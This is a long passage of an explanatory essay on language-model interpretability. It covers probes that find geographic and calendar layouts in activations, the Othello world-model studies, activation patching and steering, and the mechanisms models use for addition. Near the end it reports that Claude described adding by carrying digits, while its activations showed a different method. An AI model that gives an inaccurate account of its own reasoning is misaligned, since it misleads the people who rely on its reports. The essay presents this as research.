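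Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probes on new names, so the probes could not succeed just by memorising names. But Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a probe could still learn the geography from its own training data instead of finding it in the model's activations. Suppose Llama 2 had one direction in its activations for "in France" and another for "in Kenya", but nothing about where either country is. A probe could give the French direction a weight of 46 and the Kenyan one a weight of 0, and it would then put Lyon and Nairobi at roughly the right latitudes.

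To test for this, they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, one at a time. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to its true location than it put the place itself. In the largest model, this share was 7% when the probe had trained on other places in the same country and 16% when it had not. Random guessing would give 50%. The probe put the missing countries in roughly the right position relative to others, but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a real map, since the model could instead have directions for larger regions that include several countries.

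A probe can also read information that the model never uses. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe of one network could tell past from present in new sentences about 83% of the time, as often as when the training sentences had included both tenses. Most of this information came from the ready-made word vectors the network started with. When the researchers used random vectors instead, the probe's accuracy fell to 61%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

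Researchers can only find out whether a model uses a feature by changing that feature. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examined a probe that predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. Removing the features that mattered to both the probe and the model's own computation changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing an equal number that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

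A poor probe score can also be misleading. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a linear probe may fail because the activations contain the information in a form the probe cannot read. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes vision models that count objects. Researchers could change a model's count by swapping activations in its middle layers, even though a probe recovered little about the number of objects from those activations.

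### Stars, colours and tastes

Activations also contain layouts other than geographical maps. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (July 2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich looked for a layout of the night sky in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion weights. They put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", none of which mentioned coordinates.

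They reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and fitted a linear probe to the top few. To test the probe on Betelgeuse, for example, they fitted it to the other 187 objects and then used it to predict Betelgeuse's position. In six of the seven models, the predictions were clearly better than chance. At best, *R*² was between 0.65 and 0.85 and the typical error was 12 to 21 degrees, accurate enough to place a star in or near the right constellation.

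The layout was a sphere. A flat star chart puts some neighbouring stars at opposite edges, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of this. But leaving out Betelgeuse is not a very strict test when Rigel and Orion stay in. The model also has to complete the sentences with a neighbouring object, so two stars may have similar activations because it is about to give the same answer for both. With more general sentences, such as "the temperature of X is", the spherical structure was much weaker.

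It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. The one model without a clear sphere, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave the coordinates of over 70% of the objects to within one degree when asked directly. Models can evidently store positions far more precisely than this layout does, perhaps in a different form.

Singh and Chopra (2026) did not use a probe in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*. They gave four models with 3 to 8 billion weights short descriptions of colours, musical tones, tastes and emotions. At each layer, they used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between the items' activations with people's judgements. They fitted nothing to the human data before measuring the distances, so the layout could not have come from a probe.

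In the middle layers, colours formed a wheel, tones formed an arc, and emotions were arranged by how pleasant and how exciting they are. Tastes were in roughly the human order, but the match was noisier. The early layers showed little of this structure. Most of the layouts faded in the later layers, though the layout of emotions stayed comparatively stable. Singh and Chopra suggest that the later layers specialise in producing the output, and they warn that a similar layout is not evidence of human-like perception.

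Part of the match for colour and pitch could again come from the models comparing numbers, since they received colours as hex codes and tones as frequencies, such as 261.63 Hz. Comparing numbers can't explain the results for emotions, which the models received as words.

The layouts may also fade less than they appear to. Singh and Chopra compared entire activations, so a colour wheel could disappear from their measure just because other information had become more prominent. A probe can find a layout that makes up only a small part of the activations, which may be why Gurnee and Tegmark's maps levelled off in the later layers while Singh and Chopra's layouts faded.

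### Why the months form a circle

Earlier studies found that language models arrange the months in a circle and historical years along a curve. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains both shapes, and the maps, by how often words appear near each other.

Their theory is about word vectors, which methods such as word2vec learn from these counts alone. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability that words *i* and *j* appear near each other, and let *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ be the probabilities of each word separately. The association between the two words is

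*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / ½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ).

Two words' association is 0 if they appear together as often as chance would predict, and positive if they do so more often. Training adjusts the vectors so that multiplying two words' vectors number by number and adding up the products gives a result as close as possible to their association.

Karkada and colleagues assume that the association between two words depends only on the distance between them along some scale, so January is as strongly associated with March as June is with August. This assumption fits the months well in Wikipedia, where the association between two months falls off roughly exponentially with the time between them. Karkada and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, the numbers in the word vectors are sines and cosines of each word's position on the scale.

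To see why, suppose each of the four seasons has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with each neighbouring season and 0.2 with the opposite season.

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

To find the vectors, we look for patterns that this table only rescales. Take the pattern that gives winter 1, summer −1 and the other two seasons 0. Multiplying it by winter's row and adding up gives 1 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.8. Spring's row gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. Summer's row gives −0.8 and autumn's gives 0, so the result is the original pattern multiplied by 0.8. Mathematicians call such a pattern an eigenvector and the multiplier its eigenvalue. This table has four:

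| Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |

We scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. The pattern then gives one coordinate of each season's vector. The first pattern gives all four seasons the same coordinate, 0.74, so it doesn't distinguish them. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 place the seasons on a circle in calendar order, with winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63).

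The coordinates are the cosine and sine of the season's position in the year, multiplied by 0.63. The two eigenvalues are equal because the year has no natural starting point, and shifting the first pattern by one season gives the second. Unequal eigenvalues would stretch the circle into an ellipse. The last pattern adds 0.22 to winter and summer and subtracts it from spring and autumn, which bends the circle slightly out of its plane. Together, the coordinates reproduce the original table. For winter and spring, for example, the products of their coordinates add up to 0.74² − 0.22², or about 0.5.

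With *N* words spaced evenly around a closed scale, the wave that goes round *n* times gives word number *i* the pair of coordinates

√(2λₙ/*N*) × (cos(2π*ni*/*N*), sin(2π*ni*/*N*)),

where λₙ is the wave's eigenvalue. When associations fall off smoothly with distance, slower waves have larger eigenvalues, so the circle is the most prominent shape.

A scale with two ends, such as historical years, produces an open curve. In the vectors from Wikipedia, this curve has kinks at the two world wars because many articles discuss those years. On a map, the most prominent patterns are waves that change slowly from one side to the other. A linear probe can read a date or a latitude by adding such waves together, since a few slow ones are enough to approximate a steadily rising line.

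The proof covers only word vectors, but Karkada and colleagues found much the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A language model can also use context. The word vector for "May" lies off the circle of months because "may" is also a verb, but in Gemma, "May" moves to its place on the circle over successive layers if the text before it is "The month of the year is".

The circle remains even without the sentences in which two months appear together. Karkada and colleagues simulated removing them by setting every association between months to 0, the value for words that appear together only by chance. This would destroy the circle in the example with four seasons, because nothing would be left to place spring next to summer. But Wikipedia also contains other seasonal words. "Ski" appears more often with December than with August, while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite,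 and months that appear with the same words get similar vectors. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the months' order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, because they aren't seasonal.

The mathematical reason is that the seasonal pattern runs through the whole table of associations, which has 625 million entries for 25,000 words. Setting the 144 entries for pairs of months to 0 hardly changes it. The vectors must be much shorter than the vocabulary, here 1,000 numbers long, so that they keep the main patterns and lose the detail. Vectors with a number for every word could reproduce the zeros exactly.

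This supports the reply to Browning and LeCun that writing contains traces of the world its writers live in. Even if nobody mentioned two months together, remarks about skiing and beaches would still indicate the order of the months.

### The same maps from simple word vectors

These results also make the maps in language models less impressive. Word vectors contain no model of the calendar or anything else, and are made without a network processing sentences. If they have the same shapes as these maps, finding such a map in Llama 2 does not show that the model has anything richer than word vectors.

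Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's own data. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors and trained the same kind of linear probe. The probe reached an *R*² of 0.50 to 0.59 for the coordinates of places and 0.42 to 0.57 for the death years of historical figures. His own probes of the smallest Llama 2 model reached 0.87 and 0.78.

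The words closest to the place names suggest what the probe was using. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places were closer to the names of American universities such as Purdue. Names of southern places were closer to words such as "dengue".

Averaged word vectors are the same for every place called Springfield, so Barenholtz also tried vectors that summarise how Wikipedia uses the links to each article, with one vector for each place or person. Predictions from these vectors scored 0.79 for coordinates and 0.80 for death years, against about 0.89 and 0.82 for Llama 2 on the same items. This comparison favours the simple vectors, because each was already matched to the right place or person, while Llama 2 was given only the name. Even so, half of Llama 2's location predictions were within about 760 kilometres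 of the right place, compared with 2,450 kilometres for the article vectors.

An *R*² of 0.88 is also weaker evidence of a detailed map than it may seem. Guessing the average latitude of each place's country would give 0.96 for latitude. Within countries, the latitudes predicted from Llama 2's activations correlated at only 0.35 with the true ones. For historical figures, knowing the century would give an *R*² of almost 1, and within centuries the predictions from Llama 2 were close to useless. When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, every kind of vector he tested, including Llama 2's activations, gave worse predictions than guessing the average.

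Barenholtz did find, though, that Llama 2 holds some local geography that simple word vectors lack. He removed from its activations everything he could predict linearly from a place's country, then trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe's predictions correlated with true latitude within countries at 0.55. When he also removed what the word vectors could explain, the correlation fell only to 0.46. As he says, it is still open whether Llama 2 has a map or just a more refined set of associations.

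Barenholtz found something similar for emotions, which are closer to what people usually mean by intuition. Sofroniew and colleagues had reported that they could identify a character's emotion from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations, even when the story never named it. In similar stories written by another model, Barenholtz's averaged word vectors picked the right emotion out of twelve 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. A story about grief uses words associated with grief even if the word "grief" never appears. Sofroniew and colleagues also showed that changing these activations changes what Claude does, which word vectors cannot explain.

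### What would count as a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, set out criteria that researchers can test. Suppose that a world in state *w* gives rise to a text, and that a network reading the text computes activations *z*. The activations contain a world model if

*g*(*z*) = φ(*w*),

at least approximately, where *g* is a simple function, such as a linear probe, and φ is a description of the world that people can understand, such as a place's latitude. Accurate answers are not enough. Like Block's conversation machine, a program could play back every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table, and Li and colleagues would not say that it had a model of the game.

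Nearly all the layouts above meet this basic definition, so Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. They call a world model "learned" only if an equally simple function could not read the same thing from the network's input, and "emergent" only if such a function could not read it from the output either. For example, researchers who train a network to rate how positive a review is should expect to find that rating inside it, so it would not count as emergent.

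A world model is "causal" if it affects what the network does. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained a network only to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, and found a single neuron in it that tracked how positive a review was. The network wrote negative text when they fixed this neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. Li and colleagues also allow for "local" world models, which work only for some situations, and they suspect that a general-purpose language model will have only this kind.

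Gurnee and Tegmark's results partly meet the causal condition. They found a neuron in the smallest Llama 2 model that tracked release dates. Holding this neuron at different values changed the decade the model predicted when it completed a sentence about when a song, film or book was written. This shows that the model uses the neuron, but not necessarily the whole timeline. Researchers have gone further with a model trained on moves in the board game Othello.

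Li and colleagues say more work is needed to show that the maps meet the condition of being learned, because simple word counts already contain a rough geography. Barenholtz has since done some of that work, and Llama 2 does clearly better than simpler methods on places but barely better on dates. But requiring a model to outperform simpler methods is a demanding sense of "learned". Nothing in the word "December" itself connects it with skiing. That connection comes from training on text, whether a large network or a simple counting method picks it up, so text can teach either one how the months are related.

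The criteria are also less demanding than LeCun's, because they cover the state of the world but not how it changes when someone acts.

Many quick judgements may need only a layout of this kind. Someone asked whether a hurricane is more likely in August or February can answer from association alone, which Simon would have called recognition. Cases where association and a world model give different answers should distinguish the two. Barenholtz recommends testing such cases with items whose described place or date differs from what the surrounding words suggest. One example would be a story about Christmas on a beach near Sydney, which takes place in summer even though "Christmas" suggests winter to most English-language writers.

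## Changing the activations to find the working mechanism

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe can read, researchers change the activations while the model runs and see whether its answer changes as they predicted.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example. When someone asks Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it answers "Austin". It might have memorised this answer, or it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found a pattern for Texas in Claude's activations and replaced it with the pattern for California. Claude then answered "Sacramento". If the Texas pattern had played no part in the answer, Claude would still have answered "Austin".

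Researchers mainly edit activations in three ways. They can remove a pattern, usually by setting some activations to zero or to their average. They can also replace it with the pattern from a different input (patching), or push the activations in a chosen direction (steering). Removal gives the weakest evidence, because damaging any one of many parts of a network would spoil its answers. Replacement is more convincing, because it has to make the network give one particular wrong answer out of many possible ones.

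An edit that doesn't change the model's output is harder to interpret. The model may not use the information the edit targeted, it may have a second copy elsewhere, or the researchers may have changed the activations too little or in the wrong direction.

### A board inside a list of moves

The best-known interventions concern the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour.

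In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3, D3, C5. The data contained no rules and no mention of a board, players or colours, so the 60 playable squares appeared only as 60 different words.

The network's top prediction for the next move was illegal 93% of the time before training and only 0.01% of the time afterwards. Othello has far too many possible games for a network to memorise. As a further check, the researchers trained another copy without any games that began with one particular opening move, and it still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

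They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of the squares wrong. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks themselves, got as few as 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained copy of the network. But a nonlinear probe is powerful enough that it might have computed the board from a record of the moves, even if the network never had. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats this doubt.

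Li and colleagues resolved this doubt by editing the activations to change a disc's colour, which can change which moves are legal. If a row contains an empty square, then a white disc, then a black one, Black can play on the empty square because that traps the white disc. If the middle disc were black, the move would trap nothing in that row and might be illegal. They adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They edited every layer from a chosen one onwards, because later layers would otherwise still use the unedited board. The network then predicted moves that were legal on the edited board, even when no legal game could have led to that board.

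*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network records whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. Suppose one of its activations is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". For a black disc, this activation is +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's, so it gives a linear probe for "black" no consistent signal. Linear probes trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" were right about 99.5% of the time, compared with 75% for black and white.

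This also made the edits much simpler. To change a disc's owner, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations at each layer. If the edited board allowed ten legal moves, for example, they took the network's top ten predictions and counted as errors any illegal moves among them and any legal moves missing from them. Without an edit, the predictions averaged 2.72 errors when scored against the edited board. With the edit, they averaged 0.10, close to the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method. Erasing a disc also worked, with an average of 0.02 errors.

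This is a causal world model in Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's terms, and it does not seem to be specific to one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including Llama 2 and Mistral, and found that they had learned very similar features of the board.

### One board or many local rules

Melanie Mitchell was unimpressed by the first Othello study because its probes were nonlinear. She explains in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the results from linear probes made her reconsider. She and some collaborators tried and failed to disprove those results, but she doubts that the network has the kind of compact model a person would use.

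Her doubts come partly from a 2024 blog post by student researchers. As she describes it, they studied how individual neurons contribute to the network's representation of the board and found very specific rules. One neuron's rule was roughly that if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now count as "yours". Some of these rules are wrong in some positions, and some contradict each other, but together they nearly always produce the right board. The students concluded that the network has many heuristics and no short, general procedure for updating the board.

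This is compatible with the editing results because the two sets of findings concern partly different questions. The edits show that the network represents the board and uses that representation to choose moves, while the students' rules concern how it forms the representation. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which also looks for rules in single neurons, still describes a two-step process in which the network updates the board and then uses it to predict legal moves.

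The network does not always work out the board before the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the first layer where the whole board was right with the first layer where all the legal moves were right. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes right at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may have simpler ways to find them. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions as expected, with 0.11 errors on average. The network apparently uses both the board and some shortcuts.

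A person who knows Othello has one rule for trapping discs and can apply it anywhere, including on a larger board. Mitchell points out that a network with separate rules for A4 and its neighbours would have no rule for a square that wasn't in its training data. Keyon Vafa and colleagues later tested more directly whether such networks can apply what they have learned to new tasks. Human expertise can also resemble a set of local rules. Chase and Simon's chess master relied on a large stock of small, specific patterns.

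Othello is a favourable case for learning from text because the list of moves completely determines the board, while a nurse's notes leave out much about the infant's condition. The network also learned which moves are legal, not which are good, so it has nothing like a master's feel for a position. Still, it learned to keep track of the board, which was never included in its training data. This counts against the general claim that a system trained to predict sequences can only learn which symbols tend to follow which.

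### Information that does not reach the answer

In Othello, the direction that was best for reading the board also worked for changing it, but this is not always so. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) studied Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published copies saved during training. It compared six model sizes, each at eight points in training, on four kinds of short task with a definite answer.

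After 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, a linear probe could read the relevant information almost perfectly from the activations of models of every size. The models' own answers were much worse at that stage. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the largest model's answers scored 0.52, and they reached 0.91 only at the end of training. The information was therefore in the activations long before it had much effect on the output.

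Xun also pushed the activations along the probe's direction to test whether this would change the model's answer. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, it had no more effect than pushing them in random directions. In four others, all within the first 2,000 training steps, it made the right answer less likely. In the remaining one it made the right answer more likely, but the effect was gone by the next saved copy of the model. Chance alone would produce about two exceptions among 48, so these five are not strong evidence of an effect.

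The steering results support the paper's title less than the lag in the answers does, because steering along the probe's direction was hardly ever effective at any point in training. By the end of training, the largest model usually answered correctly, so the information must have been reaching the output by some route. Xun pushed the activations at a single layer, which is the simplest kind of edit, whereas Nanda and colleagues edited every layer. His measurements in the three largest models were also too noisy to detect small effects, and a repeat on two models from another family gave only weak support. Still, the results show that a direction chosen because it is easy to read may be the wrong one to change.

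Post-training can alter the link between what a model represents and what it answers. In *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026), six open models judged whether a person or an AI had written German texts, a judgement that people usually make by feel. Linear probes separated the two kinds of text well. Simple counts of words and phrases did too, so the texts clearly contained usable cues. But the models' answers did not reflect these cues, and the models often judged the human texts to be more AI-like than the AI texts.

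Laubrock measured the answers with *d*′, which psychologists use to separate the ability to tell two things apart from a general preference for one answer:

*d*′ = *z*(share of AI texts called AI) − *z*(share of human texts called AI),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A model that always leans towards "human" can still have a high *d*′, and one that guesses has a *d*′ of 0. On average, post-training lowered *d*′ by 0.34. For instance, if a model called 50% of human texts and 69% of AI texts "AI", its *d*′ would be about 0.5. A fall of 0.34 would bring the second figure down to about 56%.

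Post-training had the opposite effect when the models judged whether statements containing "not" were true. Probes could identify which statements were true almost perfectly in every model, but several models misjudged many statements until post-training corrected these errors.

To find where the changes occurred, Laubrock copied activations between versions of the same model from before and after a stage of post-training. From about halfway through the layers, copying the activations at the question that followed the text being judged transferred the change, but copying those at the text itself did not. So by that depth the two versions differed in how they used the text to answer, although in some models the representation of the text also contributed to the change at earlier layers.

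In another experiment, he added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training examples. Its answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but became worse than chance on chat messages. The extra training had tied its answers to cues that were misleading in chats. So a model may represent the relevant information well and still answer poorly, as GPT-4o-mini's sensory ratings also suggested.

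### Adding 36 and 59

Addition is the clearest known case of a familiar output from an unfamiliar mechanism. Children learn to add 36 and 59 in columns. Six and nine make 15, so they write 5 and carry 1, and then three, five and one make nine. Language models can give the answer, 95, without writing any steps, and several groups have tried to find out how.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They found that about 200 neurons in each of the later layers accounted for most of the models' arithmetic performance. Some responded when one of the numbers in the problem was even or fell within a certain range, and others when the result did. Each neuron slightly raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern. The researchers matched 91% of the important neurons to such a pattern.

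No single neuron needs to know the answer. Suppose there are four clues to 36 + 59, and each gives one vote to every number that fits it:

| Clue about the sum | 85 | 90 | 94 | 95 | 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is odd | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It is a multiple of 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It ends in 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| It is between 90 and 99 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Votes | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

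Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". To test the idea, they removed all the neurons for one heuristic at a time. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, on sums the heuristic applied to, and by less on other sums. The models still got most of the sums it applied to right, because the other heuristics favoured the right answer. When the models made mistakes, they had heuristics for that sum, but those heuristics supported the right answer slightly less than on sums the models got right.

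These models could not easily have used the school method, because they process "36" as a single piece of text rather than as two digits. A model that processes one digit at a time might work differently.

### Numbers on circles

Kantamneni and Tegmark see more order in the same process. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), they looked at how three models represent the numbers from 0 to 99. Part of the representation is a straight line, along which larger numbers lie further on. The rest is a set of circles. On the circle with period 10, the numbers go once round every ten steps, so 6, 16 and 36 share a position. For a number *a*, they approximate the activations by combining nine values:

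*a*, and cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*) for *T* = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line and a circle together make a helix, like a spiral staircase. To add two numbers on a circle, a model can add their angles, as when someone moves the hand of a clock forward. With period 10 each step is 36°, so 36 lies at 6 × 36° = 216° and 59 at 9 × 36° = 324°. Together they make 540°, which is one full turn and 180°, the position of 5. The other circles work in the same way:

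| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 1 (180°) | 1 (180°) |
| 5 | 1 (72°) | 4 (288°) | 0 (0°) |
| 10 | 6 (216°) | 9 (324°) | 5 (180°) |
| 100 | 36 (129.6°) | 59 (212.4°) | 95 (342°) |

The first three circles determine the last digit, since an odd multiple of 5 must end in 5. They cannot distinguish 95 from 85 or 105, so the model also needs an estimate of size, which can come from the line or the largest circle.

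The largest circle would in principle be enough for sums below 100, but consecutive numbers such as 94, 95 and 96 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would give the wrong answer. The circle with period 2 separates neighbouring numbers clearly because it puts odd and even numbers on opposite sides. A small error on the line would also give the wrong answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to the numbers in GPT-J, one of the three models, and the fit was very good (*R*² = 0.997). But when they added numbers using only their positions on this line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80% right.

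To check that the models use the helix, the researchers changed the first number in a sum such as 36 + 59, then put back only the nine-value helix approximation of the original number's activations. In GPT-J, this restored most of the support for the original answer, 7.2 on their scale compared with 8.3 when they put back the full activations. A smooth curve with nine values restored only 3.1. Removing the helix did about as much damage as removing all the information about the number at that layer.

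GPT-J's mistakes fit this account too. Of its wrong numbers, 46% were 10 too low and 28% were 10 too high, and these are the runners-up in the table of votes. Forgetting to carry, which makes a child's answer 10 too low, does not explain the low answers, because GPT-J was no more likely to give them when the last digits added up to more than 10.

Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step that combines the two angles. They suspect that the model uses an identity such as

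cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

but they did not find it in the network. The evidence for their "Clock" procedure was also weaker in Llama 3.1 than in the other two models.

### A rough size and an exact ending

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and found two paths working in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60, which gives roughly 92. The other works like a lookup table for the last digits, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the two paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

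The table entry is also used for additions that aren't written out as sums. It was active when Claude filled in the year of a reference to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume appeared in 1960. To get the year, 1995, a reader has to add 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for two numbers ending in 9, Claude's prediction changed to 1998. A model that had just memorised the sums in its training text would not behave like this.

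Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explain in *Circuit Tracing* that the tracing method follows the steps of a "replacement model", in which researchers have swapped parts of the real model for approximations that are easier to interpret. Anthropic says that the method captures only a fraction of what Claude computes and that some of the mechanisms it shows may come from the tools. It is therefore important to test those mechanisms by intervening on the real model.

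### Six months after August

The most detailed account is a study by the AI company Goodfire of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The researchers began with questions such as "What month is six months after August?" This model, like others, arranges the months in a circle, so it could get the answer by going halfway round.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that a model asked which month comes six months after August turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then turns 14 into February. They showed this by moving activations between questions. When they moved the result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result from the August question into an ordinary sum, it tended to answer "14". Before converting the sum to a month, the model also kept 9 and 21 apart, although both lead to September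 and a circle of twelve months would not distinguish them.

The circle of months is therefore a clear example of information that a probe can read but this calculation does not use, though the model may use it for something else. The circle for the answer appeared only several layers after the model had worked out the sum.

Most of the adding takes place in one layer, where 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, do much of this adding. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons of the same kind in that layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 form groups, each handling a circle with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. For 36 + 59, one group computes that the sum is odd, another that it is a multiple of 5, and another that it ends in 5. When the researchers removed only the two neurons for odd and even, the model gave more probability to numbers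 next to the correct answer, such as 94 and 96.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary of the research for general readers, calls the account compelling but incomplete. To steer the answer, the researchers had to make the circles ten times their natural size, which suggests that the model also gets information about the sum from elsewhere. They may have missed neurons with long periods, since the 28 they found did worst when both numbers were large. They also didn't study how the model turns 14 into February, and they tested only one model.

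### One procedure or a bag of heuristics

In all of these accounts, the models run several partial calculations at once, some about remainders and some about size, and only the right answer fits them all. None of the accounts has the models carrying digits or recalling every sum whole.

Nikankin and colleagues treat a neuron that is active whenever a sum ends in 5 as a heuristic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark treat it as a component that reads the circle with period 10. The neuron does the same thing under both descriptions, but they disagree about whether such neurons form a system. For addition, Feucht and colleagues have the best evidence that they do: the same small groups of neurons handle sums, months, weekdays and hours. Unrelated rules for particular sums would not be so useful for the other tasks.

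Nikankin and colleagues may still be right about arithmetic in general. They also studied subtraction, multiplication and division, and found that almost half the neurons important for each operation were important only for that one. Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix worked less well outside addition and subtraction. For dividing by 5 and multiplying by 1.5, it captured less of what GPT-J used than a standard statistical summary did. Models may well use a fairly tidy method for addition and a messier collection of rules for other operations.

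It is unclear how much any of this differs from how people add in their heads. The school method is for pencil and paper, and someone who answers 95 at once may also combine a sense that the sum is a bit under 100 with the memory that six plus nine ends in 5. Nobody has been able to test this by editing a person's number sense. The circles do seem unlike human arithmetic, although the ones with periods of 10 and 100 represent much the same information as our decimal digits.

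### How Claude explained its answer

When the researchers asked Claude how it had reached 95, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and then added the tens. This method is correct, but the researchers had found no sign of it in Claude's activations. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations, but had to find its own way to do the sums internally.

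People make the same sort of mistake. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings in a row and chose the best. About 40% of the shoppers chose the pair on the far right, and only 12% chose the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly all denied that it had played a part. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot observe how they reach a judgement, so they give a reason that would usually make sense. If Anthropic is right, Claude's explanation similarly came from common knowledge of how people add.

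Research from 2026 suggests that models can report only some of what they represent. Laubrock cites a study by Gurnee and colleagues, which found that a model can put only a small part of its representations into words and that post-training affects which part. Another study he cites found that models' activations show whether they wrote a text, even though the models fail to report this when asked. In his own pilot work, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote chat messages in the style of German students and later judged who had written them. GPT-5.4 identified at most 7% of its own messages as AI-written, and Claude at most 14%.

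Claude's method of adding therefore resembles the tacit knowledge of the nurses in Klein's research. But the nurses had no explanation at first, so the interviewers knew there was something to look for. Claude gave a fluent explanation, and only someone who had looked at its activations would have known it was wrong.

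## Whether what a model has learned carries over to new tasks

Someone who can follow an Othello game from a list of moves should need only a few examples to learn to answer a new question about the board, such as which colour has more discs along the edges. A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would have to start almost from scratch. Researchers can therefore learn something about what a network knows by testing how it generalises from a few examples of a new task, without looking at its activations.

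Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, built a test on this idea and called it an inductive bias probe. Despite its name, the test doesn't use the model's activations. It starts from a theorem that, roughly, no learning method beats any other when averaged over every rule that could have produced the data. A few examples don't determine the remaining cases, so a learner does well only if the true rule is of a kind it tends to assume. A network that has learned to keep track of the board should tend to assume that the answers to a new question depend on the board.

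### Two routes to the same board

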